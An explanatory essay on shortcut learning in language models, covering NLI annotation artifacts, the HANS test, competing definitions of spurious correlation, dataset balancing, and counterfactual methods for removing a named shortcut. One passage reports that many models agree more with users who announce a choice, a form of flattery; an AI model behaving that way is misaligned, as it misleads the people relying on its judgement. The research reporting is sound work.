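# Measuring shortcut use in language models when the correct rule is unknown

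## What a shortcut is and what ground truth can be missing

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to answer questions about arithmetic, dates and spelling by tapping a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, showed him around Germany in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans without spectators, with blinders, with other questioners, and with questioners who did not know the answer. Hans did well with strangers, which ruled out fraud by von Osten, but only if he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. He got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that people tense up as the taps approach the right number and relax when the horse reaches it, and that Hans stopped tapping when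 he saw them relax. Critics have pointed out that Pfungst never showed the converse, that a deliberate cue at the wrong number makes the horse stop there.

A language model can also reach right answers through a cue that happens to accompany them. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or different test conditions. The word can also refer to the cue that such a rule relies on. The intended rule is the one that the makers or users of a task want the model to follow.

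In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other positions. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though most people would pick shape for stars and moons. They also write that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write the intended rule down.

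### Negation and word overlap

The best-known shortcuts in language come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. To build two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits left clues to the correct label in the hypotheses. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. In the NLI data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses, the word pair "nobody is" occurs only with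 the contradiction label. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The fault lies in the mix of examples, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, and doesn't make any individual label wrong.

Another habit was to write an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. A model could therefore learn that shared words mean entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to test whether models had learned this. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a model that relies on word overlap would always answer "entailment" and be wrong on half of the pairs. For instance, "The judge called the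 lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge".

HANS covers three versions of the overlap rule, in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise in any order, an unbroken run of words from the premise, or a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd.

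They then trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, further on MultiNLI, and it scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where overlap misleads, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three versions, while guessing would have given 50%. Difficulty alone does not explain these low scores, because online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with errors split almost equally between the two answers, and three linguists averaged 97%. The rule "answer entailment whenever the words match" describes BERT's behavior only approximately, since BERT got 39% of one kind of misleading pair right (sentences with "and") and none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

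### Why a held-out test set does not help

BERT's 84% came from the usual procedure, in which researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another part that they have held back. A random split gives both parts the same distribution of inputs X and answers Y:

P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

Suppose a cue goes with the right answer in 90% of a dataset. A model that uses only that cue will score about 90% on the held-out part, because the cue goes with the right answer about as often there. A bigger test set would only make that estimate more precise. If the cue and the intended rule agree on every example, they get identical scores and the intended rule is not identifiable, meaning that no further data of the same kind would single it out. MultiNLI came fairly close to this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict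 it, and a separate rule about negation could account for 133 of the 261.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes a stark case from Urdu news. He trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of BERT's type, to separate fake articles from real ones in a corpus of 10,083. The fake ones averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because real breaking news tended to arrive as short wire reports. On a held-out fifth of that corpus the model reached an F1 score of 0.929 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Haroon then ran the model on a second corpus of 13,388 articles, half of them fake, in which both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words. It labelled 13,350 of them fake, or 99.7%, for an accuracy of 50.1%. A model that learned from the second corpus did much better on the first, with an F1 of 0.771. (Haroon gives the collapsed score as a "macro F1" of 0.005, the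 average over both classes. The counts fit that number only as the F1 for the class "real"; the average would be about a third. The collapse is no less real for that.)

Length is a good explanation of the Urdu result, but Haroon did not isolate its effect. The two corpora also differ in topic, with one leaning towards politics and the other towards cricket and film. Cutting every article in the first corpus to 50 words barely changed the score, to 0.922, but many real articles were already shorter than that, so much of the length cue remained. Haroon did not measure reliance, the degree to which changing the cue changes the model's output. This is separate from whether the cue correlates with the label in the data, which is much easier to establish.

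The study's wider claims, about English news and sarcasm, are weaker. Models Haroon moved between two English fake-news corpora also fell to 50% accuracy, but they read only the first 256 tokens (word pieces) of each article. Typical articles, both real and fake, ran well past that, so length was an unlikely cue. Publisher style is likelier, since every real article in one of the corpora came from Reuters. For sarcasm, a model trained on forum posts dropped from 0.788 to 0.642 on tweets. For a model trained on tweets and tested on forum posts, Haroon reports a collapse in one place and a technical error that prevented the run in another. Length could not have been the cue in that direction anyway, because the ironic and plain tweets in the training data were equally long.

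### Three kinds of ground truth

McCoy and colleagues could speak of a shortcut with some confidence because they knew three things. They knew the correct answer to each item (its answer label), which their templates fixed. They knew which inputs contained the cue (their shortcut labels, called group labels in the machine-learning literature), because every pair in HANS contains it by design. And they knew the intended rule, because English grammar determines who called whom. Haroon's transfer test needed only answer labels in both corpora and word counts, which are easy to get once someone has thought of length. It didn't need a written rule for telling fake news from real.

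Outside the laboratory, any of these can be absent.

Answer labels are missing when, for example, someone asks a chatbot which of two names suits a new cat. We can't mark the reply right or wrong, but we can still check whether it changes when the owner hints at a favourite.

Shortcut labels are missing when, for example, a company trains a model to flag urgent customer emails. Staff have recorded the right decision for thousands of old emails, and a written policy defines "urgent". Perhaps most of the urgent emails came through one branch office, which adds a standard signature to the bottom of each one. Nobody has noticed that the signature correlates with urgency, so the emails that carry it haven't been marked.

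The intended rule can be missing from the data. For example, a school may have a set of essays with teachers' marks and word counts, in which longer essays get higher marks. The teachers may largely agree on the marks but be unable to write down what earns them, so it is unclear whether a model that rewards length has learned a shortcut or part of what makes an essay good. People disagree about which correlations should be called "spurious" even when the data are complete.

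### Why large language models make this harder

Training data is easier to check for a small classifier with one training set than for a large language model. McCoy and colleagues could count 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting ones because MultiNLI is public and a computer can search all of it. The text used to train a large language model is vast, and developers often do not disclose it, so an outsider usually cannot make the equivalent count. Geirhos and colleagues also observed that very large datasets keep their systematic biases. Du, He and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that even for ordinary language-understanding tasks, domain experts do not fully know which biases the data contain.

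A prompt can also create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences a model learned in training from patterns it picks up from worked examples in the prompt. The same model can therefore use a shortcut under one prompt and hardly use it under another.

A fake-news classifier has one job and, at least in principle, one intended rule. A general model does thousands of jobs, and a cue that is relevant to one can be irrelevant to another. For example, a user's opinion is relevant to which restaurant to recommend but not to whether a sum is correct. Many of these jobs, such as giving advice or commenting on a draft, have no agreed answer, so answer labels are missing too.

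*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, an early attempt to apply the NLI tests to large models. It covers six cues: HANS's three versions of overlap, plus negation, position and writing style. The negation test adds an obviously true clause, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary items and 54.3% on items with the added clause. It scored 100% on the HANS pairs where shared words in a new order mislead. GPT-4 seemed to avoid this overlap shortcut but still use the negation one. However, HANS had been public for years, and without access to GPT-4's training data, nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that the model had been trained on it.

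More recent work finds other kinds of shortcut, such as reliance on option position, and the results depend heavily on how researchers look for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the right answer to every question of a multiple-choice test at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst score. This method uses answer labels and a known cue, and it assumes only that order should not matter under the intended rule. The gap reached 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For GPT-5.2, prompted to reason step by step, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in English, it rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, which is the prompt effect that Song and colleagues describe. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap. *AI Achieves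 a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) likewise reports no significant change in accuracy when the answer choices of the US law-school admission test are reordered. Larger models generally did better in Li and colleagues' tests, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found larger models more prone to shortcuts, so the effect of scale probably depends on the cue.

Agreeing with the user is another shortcut. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, and tested both options in each so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The method needs no answer labels, but it relies on a cue that Parikh chose in advance. When the user first announced a choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. When the user instead wrote "Luna is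 the better choice, right?", many newer models agreed less than they did with a neutral question. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell 28 points with "right?" and rose 48 points with the announced choice. Testing it only with "right?" would have suggested that it resists pressure from users.

Models' use of demographic stereotypes is similarly uneven. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5, pairs of texts with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. All 19 were less likely to call the African American Vernacular English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by 31 points. Sixteen also rated the writers less intelligent. A convention about dialect could arguably justify part of the gap in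 professionalism ratings, though Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for it, but it would not justify the lower intelligence ratings. Yet when he changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the one bias that auditors check most often. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that the answer format also matters, because tests that make a model pick from fixed options miss reactions to irrelevant demographic details that appear only when it writes freely.

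## What separates a shortcut from legitimate evidence

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, for instance because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers also call shortcuts spurious correlations, but seldom in that sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and recorded why researchers called correlations spurious. In 44% of the papers the reason was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal reason.

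These complaints can conflict. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. But as Bell and Wang point out, someone who predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well, and the correlation will persist. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Researchers who work on language have proposed several precise definitions, but these classify the same cue differently.

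### Correlations with single words

The strictest proposal comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. In most of their analysis the simple features are words. With two labels, a dataset is free of spurious correlations if

P(y = 1 | word i occurs) = 0.5 for every word i

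With three labels, as in NLI, the figure is one third. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with praise, but a competent speaker knows that it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences and doesn't judge by the word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they object to it in a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

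They also give a simple model of how such correlations arise. Suppose that texts containing "amazing" would be half positive and half negative, but the person collecting them rejects a negative one with probability r and draws again. For every positive text that gets in, 1 − r negative ones do, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the "amazing" texts will be positive. Collecting more text in the same way leaves that share at two thirds and only makes it easier to detect. The statistical test that goes with the model is

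z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p is the share of a word's n examples that have the label in question. At a strict threshold of z = 5, a word with 100 examples stands out only if 75% of them share a label, and a word with 10,000 examples stands out at 52.5%. Large datasets will therefore fail the test on a great many words. In SNLI the two strongest signs of the neutral label were "for" and "to".

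This test uses answer labels but requires no shortcut labels, because a computer can list every word. Its only assumption about the intended rule is that the rule never depends on one word alone. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a "simple feature" is somewhat arbitrary.

### What happens when the cue changes

Another approach is to ask what would happen if the cue were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let Z stand for some property that should not matter, and X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

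f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Deciding which properties a model's output should be invariant to requires asking whether changing them would change the correct answer. Under the definition in *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a feature is spurious if it correlates with the label but changing it would never change the label. To apply this definition, someone has to name the feature and know how the correct answer would respond to an edit, which means knowing part of the intended rule. A dataset's labels don't supply this knowledge because they cover only the texts people actually wrote, not edited versions of them.

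Veitch and colleagues think invariance is sometimes the wrong requirement. For example, a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful might change its prediction when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Perhaps book reviews are more positive than others and book buyers also click "helpful" more often, in which case the link between sentiment and helpfulness comes only from the mix of products. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that is fully invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail, even if it is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues reserve "purely spurious" for cases where, given the attribute (here, sentiment) and the part of the text it doesn't influence, the rest of the text adds nothing about the answer. In other cases, they write, the analyst has to judge based on the particular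 use.

### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein compared the two definitions in a toy world of restaurant reviews. Every sentence names a dish, followed by a verb such as "is" or "isn't" and an adjective. The verb and the adjective alone determine the sentiment. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how much more reviewers like pizza than sushi:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
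| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

With α = 0.6, the two common combinations (good pizza and bad sushi) each have probability 0.4 and the other two have 0.1. So

P(positive | pizza) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

Yet "the sushi is delicious" is exactly as positive as "the pizza is delicious". The dish predicts the label, but swapping one dish for another never changes the label. A model that relies on the dish would be right 80% of the time here and 20% of the time in a town where α is −0.6.

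Now suppose there is no preference for pizza, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Is great", "isn't awful", "is awful" and "isn't great" then each make up a quarter of the data. Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "great". No single word predicts the sentiment, so this dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But replacing either the verb or the adjective with its opposite always flips the sentiment.

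Neither definition implies the other, because a word can predict a label without the label depending on it, and dependence can also occur without prediction.

The second case is also very fragile. If only one sentence in ten contains a negation, regardless of sentiment, then 90% of sentences with "great" are positive, and "great" becomes a spurious cue under the single-word definition. This can happen even if nobody is biased. Eisenstein thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to the habits of the people who write the data. He also doubts that all these correlations deserve the same treatment, since reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

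### Necessary and sufficient cues

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replace the yes-or-no question with two probabilities. Write Y(X_i = x_i) for the label a text would have if feature i had the value x_i, and x_−i for the rest of the text, which stays fixed. The probability of necessity is

PN = P( Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y )

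In words: take a text that has the feature and the label y, and replace the feature with something else that fits. PN is the chance that the label stops being y. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P( Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding a feature to a text that lacks it, and whose label is not y, changes the label to y. Joshi and colleagues average PS over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They concede that context can override almost any feature in language, which would make nearly all features spurious to some degree. In practice, they therefore treat features with a high PS as not spurious.

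In the balanced restaurant world, adding "isn't" to any sentence reverses its sentiment. Its PS is therefore 1 for both labels, and the formula gives it zero spuriousness even though the word alone doesn't indicate the sentiment. The problem is milder in longer texts, where an added "not" seldom flips the whole label. I would still put more weight on PN, because it distinguishes cues that a good reader needs from those they can ignore.

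A sentiment classifier should usually ignore a director's name. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would be positive whoever made the film, so the name's PN and PS are both about zero, and all the definitions agree that a correlation between the name and the label would be spurious. But a name is sometimes legitimate evidence, as when a reviewer praises a film by writing that it was "on a similar level as Titanic".

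In NLI, the word "not" can be necessary for determining the label. One premise says that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If "not" is hidden, a reader can't determine the label, because the missing word might be "also". To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill such gaps with other words, then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. The first two figures are rough because they used only 20 examples, but the contrast with punctuation is clear enough.

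Even an ideal reader relies on "not", in the sense that changing the word changes the answer. Over-reliance must therefore mean answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, regardless of the other words. According to Joshi and colleagues, a model may do this because its training data pair "not" with one label, or because it never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. A model is right to change its answer when someone deletes "not" from "will not grow". But when Yuan and colleagues added "and green is not red" to a hypothesis, the correct answer stayed the same, so GPT-4's lower score counts against it.

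Word overlap is the hardest of these cases. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing one of the shared words in the hypothesis usually breaks the entailment. "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard" are all neutral, though "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed. Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has a high probability of necessity (PN) but a probability of sufficiency (PS) well below 1, since the HANS dataset has many pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it.

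I'm not fully convinced by the first half. Replacing "paid" with "liked" reduces the overlap, but it also changes the sentence's meaning, and that is what alters the answer. If they had allowed only synonyms as replacements, overlap would have had a PN near zero, so the PN depends on which replacements one samples. This matters less for a single word like "not", because the word and its meaning change together.

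### Why balancing the data does not settle the matter

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that adding, removing or reweighting examples until no word predicts the label does either too little or too much. Such balancing is the obvious remedy if every single-word correlation is spurious.

In one example of too little balancing, the training set has four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. The set is balanced because each of the four words occurs once with each label, but a model can still get every text right by memorizing the pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess on "good".

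Each text in this tiny dataset is a single pair of words, so balancing pairs as well would require a negative "very good" and a positive "not good", leaving nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes the spurious correlations and keeps the useful ones. Their proof only rules out balancing everything, and they agree that balancing a few chosen cues can help, though someone has to choose those cues.

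Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried large-scale balancing on real data by weighting training examples so that thousands of words at once would come closer to an even split between labels. This reduced single-word imbalance in SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates). It increased the imbalance in MultiNLI, which had little to begin with. The table gives the average distance from an even split for single words, and the average distance from the dataset's overall split for a random sample of 200 word pairs.

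| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Word pairs became less balanced in all three datasets, as the "very good" example predicts. Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on the reweighted data. They compared its accuracy on test items where a word appears with its usual label and on items where it appears with an unusual one. This comparison requires answer labels and a list of words, but no specially built test set. On SNLI and QQP, the model still did better on the usual items (p ≤ 0.000012). On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and absent after it. Smaller networks trained on no other text remained biased on all three datasets, so RoBERTa's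 earlier training cannot fully explain the bias.

These p-values measure how sure one can be that a gap exists, not how large it is. Part of the gap may also come from examples that are legitimately harder. SNLI's premises describe photographs, so a hypothesis with the word "favorite" is nearly always neutral, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the rare "favorite" examples with another label are poor quality. A careful human might also do worse on those examples.

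When a cue is necessary, balancing the labels also has the limit that a model may still perform unevenly across values of the cue. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on NLI pairs with high word overlap, with the labels evenly split, and tested them on pairs with low overlap. The models did poorly, especially on entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. For example, a model needs vocabulary to recognize that "the whole week" means "the entire week", but it needs geography to infer "stays in a cold place" from "lives in the northern part of Canada". When Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a planted punctuation mark instead of overlap, performance hardly differed between the groups.

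Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance would be desirable. Writers leave most of the context unsaid, and readers fill it in with defaults, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model without any defaults would be bad at reading. (They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want a model to use as defaults.) But a model may apply a default where the text leaves the matter open. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be positive or negative, and it answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. They would prefer a model that could abstain or ask.

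### The case that spuriousness needs domain knowledge

Eisenstein concludes that we cannot meaningfully define spuriousness without domain knowledge, which includes knowing the particular task and how its texts and labels come about.

1. Almost every word correlates with the label in real text. Even in the restaurant world the correlations vanish only if α is exactly 0 and negation is exactly balanced, and a richer grammar adds more conditions of this sort. Correlation alone therefore cannot pick out the harmful cues.
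2. The dish differs from "isn't" because changing the dish leaves the sentiment alone. This is a claim about causes, and the two toy cases show that single-word correlations don't reveal it.
3. To support a claim about causes, one needs a model of what the label depends on. Nobody is likely to write one that covers every fluent sentence.
4. People can write partial models, for instance that the sentiment of a film review doesn't depend on which actors are in the film. They get these from knowing the task.
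5. Even a complete causal model would treat "isn't" and "great" alike, because the sentiment depends on both. Researchers who worry when a model associates "not" with contradiction, but not when it associates "great" with praise, need some further reason.

I find the first two steps hard to dispute. A competent reader who judges whether an edit changes the answer without writing down a model is still using knowledge of the task, so that case doesn't refute the third. The argument's main weakness is the word "no" in its conclusion, because the premises cover definitions in terms of correlation or causes but don't directly cover a definition that mentions neither.

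### Failure under realistic shifts

The best candidate for a definition is the complaint that Bell and Wang found most often: a feature is spurious if it stops working when the data change in realistic ways. One can test this without settling what causes what, by collecting labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used and checking whether the feature still works there.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

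This version is too narrow for some of the best-known cases. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, shape fully determined the label, so location added no further information even in training. Location would therefore not count as spurious, although the network relied on it and failed when location changed. A looser version avoids this problem by calling a rule a shortcut if its accuracy falls sharply in deployment. The rule learned by Haroon's Urdu fake-news classifier would qualify without anyone having to establish that length was the cue.

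There is also evidence that failing under shift is different from not being causal. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used only causal features with models that used every available feature on 16 tabular prediction tasks. The models with every feature were more accurate on every task, both on data like the training data and on data from a new domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features had changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal ones had stayed stable, so the experiment did not meet the conditions under which causal features should predict better. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but it makes it harder to decide which cues to trust, because the label "causal" did not show which features would stay stable. None of this work used text, where the pattern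 may differ.

I think the choice of shifts brings domain knowledge back in. Bell and Wang observe that if a correlation had to survive every possible shift, every correlation would be spurious, since some possible dataset breaks it. The test therefore depends on which shifts count as "realistic". For example, a classifier may work on photographs from another city but fail on photographs from another continent. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely say which data they have in mind. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariant models keep their advantage under certain shifts, but they use a causal model to pick out those shifts, in which the causes and the overall mix of labels stay the same and only the accidental association changes.

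Eisenstein mentions a general principle that might reduce the need for judgement. How often people use a word tends to change from one setting to the next, while its meaning mostly does not, so cues based on frequency should fail first. This would explain why "pizza" is a riskier cue than "amazing". But the principle is a rule of thumb about language, so it is itself a broad piece of domain knowledge.

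Some cues are also objectionable even though they remain predictive under distribution shift. Online abuse heavily targets minority groups, so words like "gay" correlate with toxic comments, and Bell and Wang describe that correlation as true and stable. A moderation filter that uses it may stay accurate overall across platforms while removing innocent posts by gay users. A shift test can reveal this only if someone decides in advance to test on those posts.

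Even so, the shift definition requires less than the others. Its user has to specify the setting and collect answer labels there, but does not need shortcut labels or a written rule. This is feasible for a fake-news classifier, though a general-purpose assistant has no single setting to specify.

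## What a model and unlabelled text can and cannot reveal

Two hypothetical mail services each train a spam filter. Staff at the first label a message as spam mainly because it asks for money, and such messages happen to use the word "urgent" often. Staff at the second label a message as spam mainly because it presses the reader to act at once, and such messages often ask for money too. Deleting "urgent" should not change the correct label at the first service, but it can at the second.

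The two services can still have exactly the same emails and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a numerical example that fits this story. Half of the messages are spam. A request for money matches the label 75% of the time (present in spam, absent otherwise), "urgent" matches it 85% of the time, and the two cues err independently. This gives the same table at both services:

| Asks for money | Says "urgent" | Share of emails | Chance of being spam |
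|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 34% | 94% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 65% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 35% |
| No | No | 34% | 6% |

A well-trained filter at either service would learn the values in the last column. Deleting "urgent" from a message that asks for money would lower its spam score from 94% to 35% at both services. That drop is the filter's reliance on the word, and anyone who can run the filter on edited messages can measure it. But the word is a shortcut only at the money service, and one cannot tell from the filter and the emails which service they come from, however many emails there are.

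Even when a cue doesn't predict the label, the data can't show whether changing the cue would change the label. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, consider the simplest case, a yes-or-no cue that may influence a yes-or-no label. Suppose half of the messages with "urgent" are spam, and so are half of those without it. The word might never matter, or adding it might reverse every message's label, turning as many messages into spam as it turns into non-spam. The data are consistent with both possibilities and everything in between. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of statistical independences bounds how often changing the cue would change the outcome. Eisenstein's balanced restaurant reviews are an extreme case, since "isn't" didn't predict the sentiment but always reversed it.

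### Removing a shortcut that someone has named

More is possible once someone has decided that a particular cue should not matter. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes the shortcut and its possible values as known. The method needs a second model that can rewrite a text so that the shortcut takes a chosen value and the rest stays the same, but it needs no answer labels, training data or annotations of which texts contain the cue.

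Let Y be the label (0 or 1), S the value of the shortcut and X the text. In a short biography, Y might be the person's occupation and S their gender. X_Y stands for the part of the text that bears on the label, such as a description of duties. Matton and colleagues assume that the label affects the text only through X_Y, that X_Y and S are independent among texts with the same label, and that only the association between S and Y changes between training and use. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its expected error stays the same however that association changes. The best such predictor is

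f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X_Y)

Counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) makes one version x_s of the text for each shortcut value s, runs the model M on every version, and takes a weighted average:

f_w(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · M(x_s)

Matton and colleagues prove that this average equals f* if each weight is P_train(S = s | X_Y), the share of training texts with this content that had the value s. If the model has learned the training data perfectly, M(x_s) is the probability of a positive label given the content and the value s. Averaging over s in its training proportions then gives the probability of a positive label given the content alone, which is f*.

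The same assumptions give a simple formula for what the shortcut does to a single score. It is in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of M(x_s) = log-odds of f*(x) + λ(s)

λ(s) = ln [ P_train(S = s | Y = 1) / P_train(S = s | Y = 0) ]

Suppose a cue appears in 80% of positive training examples and 20% of negative ones. Its λ is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Its counterpart (the other value of S) appears in 20% of positive examples and 80% of negative ones, so its λ is −1.39. A text whose true probability is 0.5 (log-odds of 0) then scores 0.8 with the cue and 0.2 with the counterpart. A text whose true probability is 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The cue multiplies those odds by 4, for a score of 36/37, or about 0.97, and the counterpart divides them by 4, for a score of about 0.69.

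| True probability | Score with cue | Score with counterpart | Plain average | Optimal weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.90 |

Without any correction, the balanced text with the cue (0.80) outranks the much stronger text with the counterpart (0.69). Plain averaging restores the right order but pulls the scores towards the middle, so that 0.9 becomes 0.83. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the ranking, though they generally spoil the calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Equal weights are therefore good enough for picking out the hundred most likely cases, but not for deciding to act whenever the probability passes 90%.

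### Why the weights are out of reach, and how to guess them

The optimal weights depend on the training data, and Matton and colleagues point out that in general they cannot be identified from the trained model and unlabelled test texts. Scoring edited texts gives the difference between the two shifts in the formula, here 2.77, but not the shifts themselves. The difference would also be 2.77 if the cue had appeared in 50% of positive training examples and about 6% of negative ones. A text that scores 0.8 with the cue and 0.2 without it would then have a true probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5, and the optimal weights would be 0.2 and 0.8. Test texts in which the cue is equally common in both classes would look the same in either case. Under these assumptions, knowing the overall share of positive labels would be enough to identify the weights, because f* has to average to that share, but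 the share is itself information about the labels.

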